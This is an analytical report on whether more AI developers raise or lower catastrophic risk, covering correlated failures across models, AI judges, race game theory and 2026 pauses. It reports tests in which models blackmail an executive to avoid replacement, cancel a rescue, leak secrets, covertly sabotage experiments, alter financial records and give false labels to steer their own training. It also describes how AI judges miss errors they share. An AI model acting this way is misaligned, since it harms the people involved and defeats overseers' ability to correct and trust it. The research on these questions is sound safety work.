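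Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty estimates also reflected how tempting each wrong answer was. They counted agreement as excess only if it went beyond what ability and difficulty predict. On HELM, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

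This doesn't prove that the models are independent, and Jo and colleagues don't claim it does. Their method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations looked like noise, though these models presumably have much in common. The correlations appeared only as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

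They can't tell whether the models on HELM are independent or so alike that the method fails. For Hugging Face's leaderboard, which has a wider mix of models, they conclude that some of the excess is real, because the models cluster by developer rather than by what they are good at.

The right baseline depends on its purpose. Someone who hopes to reduce shared failures by making developers use different data needs to know whether similar data causes those failures, and should control for question difficulty. Someone who wants one model to catch another's mistakes should not, because if both models miss a flaw that is hard to see, the second model was no help, even if neither learned from the other. The objection of Jo and colleagues therefore weakens the evidence that developers are copying one another's faults, but it gives much less reason to expect their systems to catch different mistakes.

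In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether anything visible from outside the models predicts which pairs fail together. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, to 100 open-ended prompts. They then measured how much better a program compressed two models' answers together than separately, because text with shared patterns compresses well together. They repeated this with the characters of each answer scrambled and used the difference between the two results to remove the effect of which characters a model uses. The resulting measure mostly reflects how the text is put together.

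They separately gave the models ten tests, five times each, and recorded how often two models gave the same wrong answer. Pairs whose writing differed more in structure shared fewer failures. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the association was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten tests. The fifth of pairs that differed most in structure had about half as much excess shared failure as the fifth that differed least. When the pairs were sorted instead by how much their answers differed in meaning, excess shared failure was almost the same across the groups.

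Their baseline partly addresses the objection about difficulty. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. But they used each model's overall error rate, so questions that every model gets wrong can still make a pair look correlated. The association is also modest, explaining about 5% of the variation that the other factors don't explain. Still, it is evidence that some lineages are more different than others and that the difference has some effect on whether they fail together.

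### Judges that share the mistake

Developers increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another, since people can't read everything that models produce. Choosing a judge from another company keeps a model from grading its own work, but it doesn't ensure that the judge reasons differently.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84, partly because better models both resemble the judge and deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, and all were statistically significant. In one case, a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from a large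 Llama model, from Meta. On a multiple-choice version graded with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues describe a simple way for this to happen. If a judge model would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer as right when another model gives it. In their data, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is different. A weaker model checking a stronger one would often underrate it in this way.

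Goel and colleagues found a more hopeful result when they trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. This suggests that a second lineage can add something the first lacks, provided the two actually differ.

### From shared mistakes to shared misalignment

Two models can miss the same chemistry question and still have quite different goals, because exams measure what models know and how they reason, not what they do with those abilities. The most direct evidence on whether several lineages share misaligned behaviour comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 tested 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios.

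In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email. It reads that an executive, Kyle, will replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company has now dropped. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the replacement. In a variant, the new model shares the old one's goals, so the replacement is the only conflict. In another, nobody threatens the model, but a rival company that shares its goal asks it for secret documents. In the most contrived scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen, and the model can cancel the call for help.

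The table gives the share of 100 runs in which selected models did the harmful thing.

| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking secrets, goal conflict only | Cancelling the rescue, threat and goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
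| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% | – |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% | – |

The dashes mark models that Anthropic left out of the last scenario because they sometimes cancelled the alert even with no motive, which suggested that they had misunderstood it. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, once in 100 runs.

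The researchers took the consistency across companies to mean that the misbehavior is "not a quirk of any particular company's approach" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They had tuned the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, and hadn't necessarily expected the other models to do so to such an extent. This consistency is fairly good evidence of a shared weakness. If the same circumstances arose everywhere at once, they could cause models from several lineages to misbehave at the same time.

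But the differences are also large, and many are between models from the same company. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs and GPT-4o in 15%. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% and Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model, in 10%. The ranking also changes between columns. Qwen3-235B, for example, rarely blackmailed but usually leaked. If there were one hidden fault that a model either had or didn't have, the columns should look more alike. And since the researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options, the rates are weak evidence of how often any of these models would blackmail or leak in ordinary use.

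*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, later reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies and got a very different result. Every model refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or reached the length limit partway through what read like a refusal. *Narration-of-Thought* argues that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic had published its scenarios and code, so developers could have prepared for them. If that is why the newer models pass, the lineages have improved together on a known test, and the result doesn't show whether they also share unknown faults.

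Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, did look for new scenarios, using models from six developers, and found failures that differed much more between models. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has ordered. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20, and the other ten models, including Google's own Gemini 3.5 Flash, never did in 200 runs combined. However, models from all six developers disobeyed openly. Every model other than Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team, from 2 runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 for Claude Opus 4.6.

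In another scenario, a founder asks for help with files that would show he paid himself out of his failing company's money. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

A third experiment did find a fault that was much more common in one company's models. The researchers asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused, on ethical grounds, to follow an order such as helping with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that training would use this label to discourage such refusals. Five Claude models gave the false label in 62% to 86% of cases, while GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did so in 1% to 14%. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3%, so the expected effect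 on training changed the label. In this case, a judge from another lineage would have caught most of what a Claude judge concealed.

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a ranking. They searched for failures in particular models and chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to give weight to. A similar search aimed at GPT or Gemini might find failures specific to those models. Such a result would still be evidence of some independence, since the lineages would be failing in different ways.

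The two sets of experiments suggest that many models are willing to override people under pressure, but that they differ widely in how they do so and whether they hide it. None of the tests shows a model pursuing a lasting goal of its own in every setting, so they can't settle how often several lineages would be misaligned in a way that could lead to a takeover.

### What a shared draw does to the odds

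A simple model puts the two possibilities together. With probability *s*, all the lineages share one draw from the urn, and are either all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise each draws independently. With *p* and *n* as before,

P(at least one misaligned) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

P(all misaligned) = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*

The first is the risk under the weakest-link rule and the second is the risk under the one-defender rule. With five lineages and a *p* of 20%:

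| Chance of a shared draw (*s*) | At least one misaligned | More than half misaligned | All misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.2% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 66.8% | 5.9% | 0.23% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Correlation between lineages weakens both the argument that more developers raise the risk and the argument that they lower it. If all lineages share the same draw, five carry exactly the risk of one. When *s* is 50%, the difference in risk between five lineages and one is half what it would be if the lineages were independent. Five lineages then add 24 percentage points to the risk under the weakest-link rule, instead of 47, and remove 10 points under the one-defender rule, instead of 20.

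Correlation nevertheless weakens the case for mutual checks more. Mutual checks can make catastrophe very unlikely only if everything rarely fails together, and even a small correlation makes that much more likely. If *s* is just 1%, the chance that all five are misaligned is seven times higher than with no correlation, while the chance that at least one is misaligned hardly changes. If *s* is 50%, the first chance is about three hundred times higher and the second is about a third lower.

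Under the one-defender rule, adding lineages never brings the risk below *sp*, which is 10% in this example. A second lineage cuts the risk from 20% to 12%, and all further lineages together can cut it by only two more percentage points. Under the weakest-link rule, the risk keeps rising towards 60% as lineages are added.

Nobody knows the real value of *s*, and similarity on exams doesn't convert into it. The value probably differs by type of fault. A mistake in one company's training data would affect one lineage, but a flaw in a method that every company uses could affect them all. Goel and colleagues found that models become more alike as they become more capable, though Jo and colleagues later questioned the baseline. If the finding holds, *s* may also rise as the systems become more dangerous.

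Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a similar effect, even if no developer copies another. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, depending on how hard alignment is, and the lineages are independent given that difficulty. The average *p* is still 20%, but the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.26%, about eight times what it would be if *p* were known to be 20%, because if alignment is hard, all five developers face a higher risk of failure.

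The shared-draw model leaves out a further effect, which concerns what happens when the draws do differ. Let *q* again be the chance that a misaligned system gets its way against an aligned one of equal strength. Going from one lineage to two now changes the risk by

(1 − *s*) × *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

The shared draw makes this change smaller but can't reverse its sign, which depends only on whether *q* is above one half. Shared blind spots, however, could raise *q*. An aligned system may miss a rival's sabotage if it relies on a mistake that both systems make, just as the AI judges passed wrong answers when they made the same mistake. If that happened often enough to push *q* above one half, adding a second lineage would raise the risk instead of lowering it.

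## Do more competitors make each developer less careful?

The calculations so far assume that a lineage has the same chance of being misaligned, *p*, whether it has one rival or ten. If developers who fear a rival test less or release sooner, *p* rises with *n*, and each new lineage makes the existing ones more likely to be misaligned as well as adding its own chance of failure. Most research on this effect uses game theory to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

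### Giving up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first such models. In it, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

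A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The teams' *enmity*, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so

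*s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*)

or zero if µ is at least *en*. With µ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions matters less often, while a cut helps it just as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

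| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| µ = 1, own capability | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| µ = 1, everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |
| µ = 5, nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, own capability | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| µ = 5, everyone's capability | 9.7% | 14% | 22% |

An extra team usually raises the risk, with two exceptions. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and capability matters enough, they all choose complete safety, and another team changes nothing until *n* exceeds µ/*e*. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, more teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

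When teams know everyone's capability, the best team cuts safety only as far as it must to stay ahead of the second best. Adding teams narrows the gap between the top two, so the best team cuts safety further. Today's public rankings, which place the leading developers a few points apart, make their situation closer to this case than to one where capabilities are unknown.

Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to real developers. First, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so extra teams don't add chances of disaster the way extra draws from Scher's urn do. The number of teams affects risk only through how careful they are. Second, the only drawback of safety is that it makes a team less likely to win the race, so a team with no rivals would choose complete safety and face no risk. This surely makes a lone developer look safer than it would be, since it might be careless because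 it is short of money, impatient or wrong about the danger.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

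They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only up to a critical market size, and that above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely warn about a technology and still spend billions building it.

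Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In markets smaller than the same critical size, it can also lower the risk of doom, because each firm then has enough for both speed and safety, but it raises the risk in larger markets. So restricting chips could increase the risk if there are only two or three developers.

### When developers can watch each other stop

A team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses once and can't respond to what its rivals do. Real developers choose again every month, and one might slow down if it saw the others do so. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Both advance their technology at the same steady speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While the leading firm is advancing, there is a *hazard*, a risk per unit of time,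 of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard is gone and they keep earning from what they have built.

Suppose another month of scaling would raise a firm's profits by 3% for good, with a 2% chance of ending them. The firm should go on. As the technology becomes more dangerous the monthly hazard climbs, and when it reaches 3% the firm should stop. In general a firm stops when

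proportional gain in profits from scaling ≤ hazard

How much a firm gains by advancing its technology depends on how advanced its rival is. A firm level with its rival can win customers by moving ahead, whereas a firm whose rival never got started already has most of them. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading technology always ends up between two points. The lower is where a monopolist would stop. The upper is where a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its equally advanced rival was about to stop for good.

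Neither firm goes past the upper point as long as each can see immediately when the other stops. Beyond that point, even taking a lead is not worth the risk, so a firm would want to stop once the other had. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will too.

In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises profits at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time, and firms also compete for market share. If being ahead didn't win market share, both firms would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. With competition for market share as strong as in one of the paper's charts, the upper point is at a hazard of 0.8, and the lower one works out at about 0.43.

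Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper bound applies to any number of firms. If the market-share formula in this example is extended to more firms, the upper bound on the hazard rises to 0.97 with three firms and 1.1 with five, and it cannot exceed 1.3 with any number of firms. So the first rival adds half the pressure that any number of rivals could add, and the fifth firm adds very little. The bound is only a maximum, though, and the firms may not reach it.

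The rest of their results cover only two firms. If news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stopped falls further behind its rival in the meantime, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. If news travels fast, the firms overshoot the upper point by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. In their worked example, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if the delay averages more than 15 times as long as a disaster would take to arrive, because the firms place such a high value on the safe profits that follow a joint stop.

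Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be irrational and never stop whatever happens. How much each trusts the other to be rational then leads to one of three outcomes:

- With low trust, neither firm ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at once, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first.
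- With high trust, stopping first pays whenever the rival is too likely to hold out, so two rational firms rarely race forever.

With the same example values and an average delay of two units of time, trust counts as low when each firm gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational, and as high above about 17%. If each gives the other a 50% chance, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%. These thresholds are low because the example's hazard is twice the gain from scaling. A firm that thought the danger was smaller would need more trust before it stopped.

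Faster news of a rival's actions doesn't always help firms stop together. It encourages a firm to stop first, since its rival will soon follow, but it also reduces what the firm loses by waiting to check that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can break an agreement to stop together.

More competitors would probably make trust harder, though Fudenberg and Koh don't prove this. The hazard continues if even one firm never stops, so each firm has to trust all of its rivals. If a firm has four rivals, judges them independently, and is 90% sure that each is rational, it is only 66% sure that all four are.

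They also point out that the results depend heavily on the assumptions that stopping is permanent and makes everyone safe. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a firm that already faces a severe hazard has less to lose by continuing, and a higher hazard can prolong the race. If firms can resume development, the upper bound no longer holds, and the threat of resuming can either keep the race going or lead both firms to stop much earlier.

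Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows both pauses and lasting danger. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero to full, while safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. The hazard is zero until the leading firm passes the safe level. In one equilibrium, both firms race. In the other, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*, the firms settle at the safe level and advance only as fast as it rises, because each knows that if it pulled ahead, its rival would soon race to catch up.

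If the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing isn't. At intermediate levels both are possible, and at high levels only pacing is. For pacing to be worth at least as much as racing to both firms, the hazard they would face by racing must be at least

(1 − *g*) × (growth in each firm's profits when both advance at full speed)

If racing together raised profits by 20% a year and safety advanced at half of full speed, the firms would be better off racing as long as the hazard of a disaster stayed below 10% a year. That threshold is alarming for anyone outside the firms, because the firms count only their own lost profits and the model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

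Pacing also becomes harder if a firm can hide its most capable systems for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information usually increases the danger. But in their model, a team that learns it has a close rival can only cut its safety, because it has no later chance to reward restraint. When firms can respond to one another, information also helps them cooperate. The net effect depends on whether developers mainly learn how close their rivals are or whether those rivals have slowed down.

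### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A competitor might hurry because being first may win it a prize, and because it may ignore the part of the risk that falls on others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two reasons in a model of a *takeoff*, the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hope to gain.

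With three labs racing, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The gap between these probabilities arises because the labs compete for the prize and because each neglects others' losses. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap. Competition accounts for less if the neglect is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

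Under a common rule, one more month of delay reduces the industry's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting, so the industry accepts the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 points. A lab that is one of three counts only a third of that reduction, so it accepts the same month only if the hazard falls by at least 0.75 points. With five labs, the threshold would be 1.25 points. The prize raises each lab's threshold further, and this increase also grows as the hazard is divided among more labs.

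Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. At that speed, the labs refuse a month of delay even though it would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 points. Discounting and neglect explain only 0.75 points of this reluctance. The contest looks so important partly because it has to account for whatever those two leave unexplained. If takeoff took less than about 13 months, or if full-speed development carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no strength of contest would produce the assumed speed.

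More labs make each lab race harder, and so become less careful, if the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may become more careful and do less research as the number of labs grows. But in Gan's calibrated cases, total risk still rises because this added care doesn't offset the newcomer's hazard.

Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who expect that if one lab credibly commits to holding back, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit comes from a rule that binds every lab.

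### People and language models in the same game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Domingos and Han had people play a game in which two companies race. In each round, a player develops safely and moves 1 step, or unsafely and moves 1.5. An unsafe round also earns more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two split them if they are tied. But a winner may then lose everything it has earned in a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's rounds that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

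Even in the 90% version, players have an incentive to take a little risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always develop safely tie at 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize but runs a 10% chance of losing everything, for an average of about 99 points. If the other does the same, both take more risk and neither gets ahead.

Domingos and Han's planned comparison of the 60% and 90% versions showed no clear difference in behaviour. In unplanned analyses, a player's unsafe choices were associated with the opponent's previous move, whether the player was ahead or behind, and the player's own first move. The main pattern was that players who were behind made more unsafe choices. If it holds outside the laboratory, the least careful developers may be those trailing the leader, and each added competitor puts one more developer behind. But every race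 had exactly two players, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding a competitor.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models in August 2026 and varied the number of players from two to five. Unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily from three players to five, and the pattern differed between models. Even models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to rivals and to falling behind.

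Some of the models may not have understood the game. They could recite the rules but sometimes lost track of the score or miscalculated expected payoffs. Some played differently when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or relabeled the two choices, without changing the rules. Adding players also changed the payoffs as well as the amount of rivalry. If everyone develops safely, each player earns 1 point a round with two players but loses 0.2 with five, because the players split a fixed benefit while each still gives up the same number of points for safety.

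At most, these experiments suggest that falling behind can tempt real developers to take risks when being ahead is rewarded. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas a misaligned system could hurt everyone. The players also knew the exact odds and had no regulators, employees or customers to answer to.

### Buyers and the value of being first

Competition can also reward safety. Drug companies compete fiercely to reach the market, yet they rarely cut safety to get there first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to strict approval rules, heavy liability and buyers who strongly prefer proven medicines. AI has few of these protections, and its buyers struggle to judge how safe a model is. The drug industry shows that competition needn't make companies careless, but it is weak evidence that AI developers will be careful without similar protections.

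*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead developers to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes that haven't happened yet. A company that leaks its customers' data loses those customers, but after an AI takeover there would be no customers left to switch to a rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that developers have little commercial reason to prevent harm to third parties when nobody can trace it to them. Competition may well make chatbots more reliable, then, without reducing the risk of catastrophic misalignment.

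Rivalry can even slow developers down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm may wait for a rival to deploy a risky technology first so that it can learn from what happens. Firms instead rush to deploy too soon when moving first brings an advantage, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Similarity between lineages, which makes them fail together, could therefore also make their developers rush.

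A more fundamental objection is that racing makes sense only if being first is very valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces the rivalry between the United States and China to the belief that whoever builds AGI first could dominate the world, and cites analysts who doubt that belief. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could stop a country from using superintelligence to neutralise another's nuclear weapons, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead.

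The formal models support the logic of this objection. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with zero enmity take no risks, however many teams there are. In Fudenberg and Koh's market-share example, firms that gain nothing from being ahead stop where a monopolist would. Gan finds that labs that published every advance immediately would slow to the pace a common rule would set. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's technology, so each would bear the full hazard it created.

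But a mistaken belief that the first developer to arrive takes everything is enough to start a race. The prize can also be much smaller than world domination. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model compete only for profits, and ordinary commercial leadership can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers seem unlikely to stop racing merely because no lead is decisive.

### How much carelessness cancels the benefit?

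Rivalry raises the risk from each lineage, and a larger number of lineages may lower the risk from all of them together. The majority rule, under which catastrophe requires more than half of the lineages to be misaligned, gives a simple way to compare the two effects. If a lone lineage's risk is 20%, three independent lineages carry the same risk when

3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 0.20

which gives a *p* of about 29%. So going from one lineage to three helps if competition leaves each one's chance of misalignment below 29%, and hurts if it pushes it higher. With five lineages the limit is about 33%.

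The table gives the limits for three lineages under each rule and for different starting risks.

| Risk with one lineage | Limit, weakest-link | Limit, majority | Limit, one-defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 29% | 58% |
| 40% | 16% | 43% | 74% |

Under the weakest-link rule, every limit is below the starting risk, so extra lineages would help only if rivalry made each developer much *more* careful. Under the one-defender rule, rivalry could nearly triple a 20% starting risk before the extra lineages stopped helping.

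The majority rule leaves the widest margin when alignment is fairly easy. If a lone developer's risk is 5%, competition can multiply each developer's risk by 2.7, to about 13.5%, before three lineages become worse than one. If the lone developer's risk is 40%, a rise to just over 43% is enough to make three worse. Shared faults also narrow the margin. If a lone developer's risk is 20%, three lineages become worse than one when each developer's risk passes 29%. A 50% chance that all three share a single draw from the urn lowers that limit to about 25%.

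Nobody has measured how much an added competitor changes a real developer's *p*, but Gan's illustrative figures would put it far past the limit. Gan assumes the weakest-link rule, under which a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Under that rule, a 75% total risk spread evenly over three independent labs means about 37% for each. Those same individual risks would give a total of 31% under the majority rule, compared with 4.1% for a single developer working at the coordinated pace. But if three labs kept to that pace, each would have a risk of about 1.4%, and the chance that two or more were misaligned would be below 0.1%.

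## Does rivalry leave developers time to stop and fix problems?

A developer can intend to be careful and still lack the time to investigate a problem. Suppose engineers notice during training that a model has opened files outside its task. The behaviour might come from a badly built test, or it might be the first sign of a goal nobody intended. To find out, they have to stop the run, read the logs, reproduce the behaviour, change the training and test again. This could take days or many months, since evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

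A developer's *margin for safety* is the time it can spend investigating and fixing problems without losing something it won't give up, usually its place among the leaders. Critics of a multipolar world argue that close rivals shrink this margin to almost nothing. A developer with a year's lead can investigate a problem for six months and still be first, but a six-week lead is too short for that.

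The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of how far a developer would fall behind if it stopped. The 8-point, four-month gap between closed and open-weight models means the frontier moves by roughly 2 points a month. A developer that stopped for two weeks would fall about one point behind. If it stopped for four months and nobody else slowed, it would end up about level with the open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score in October, so neither had a lead that would have let it stop without falling behind the other.

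A company can still choose to fall behind. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), notes that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while the benefits go to society at large.

### When only one developer stops

Suppose three independent lineages each have a 20% chance of being misaligned, and a long pause would let a developer cut its own lineage's chance to 5%. Under the weakest-link rule, where one misaligned lineage is enough for catastrophe, the total risk is 48.8% if nobody pauses. It falls only to 39.2% if one developer pauses, and to 14.3% if all three do. A developer with no rivals could cut the total risk from 20% to 5% by deciding to pause.

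But if one aligned lineage is enough to prevent catastrophe, one developer's pause cuts the total risk from 0.8% to 0.2%, the same proportional reduction a sole developer would get by pausing. Whether a lone pause achieves much therefore depends on how much harm one misaligned system can do while the others are aligned.

However, the developer that paused must still be near the frontier when the world needs its system. If the pause needed to make its model safe puts it a year behind, that model may be too weak to stop a misaligned one. The outcome would then depend on the other two lineages, and the chance that both are misaligned is 4%, five times the risk if nobody had paused.

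### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Until February 2026, the policy included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

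This comes close to making the margin-for-safety argument company policy. The condition is defensible, since a careful developer that drops out leaves frontier development to others who may be less careful. But it releases Anthropic from the pledge when the race is closest.

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said they would favor a pause if rivals joined. They risk little by saying this while nobody expects the rivals to join. Their statements could still matter, because in the race models where firms can watch each other stop, a firm stops only if it expects the other to follow.

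### The pauses of 2026

Developers did stop some of their work in 2026. The table lists four cases.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What rivals did | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | July attack on Hugging Face; signs of critical cyber ability in Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Anthropic paused some training; SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 | Over; largest run restarted August 28 |
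| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised actions by its agents in tests | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some training | Mostly over by August 31; some environments still paused then |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon | Over since October 1 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model strayed beyond its authorised scope in tests | No date given | Google completed its Gemini 4 range | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by November |

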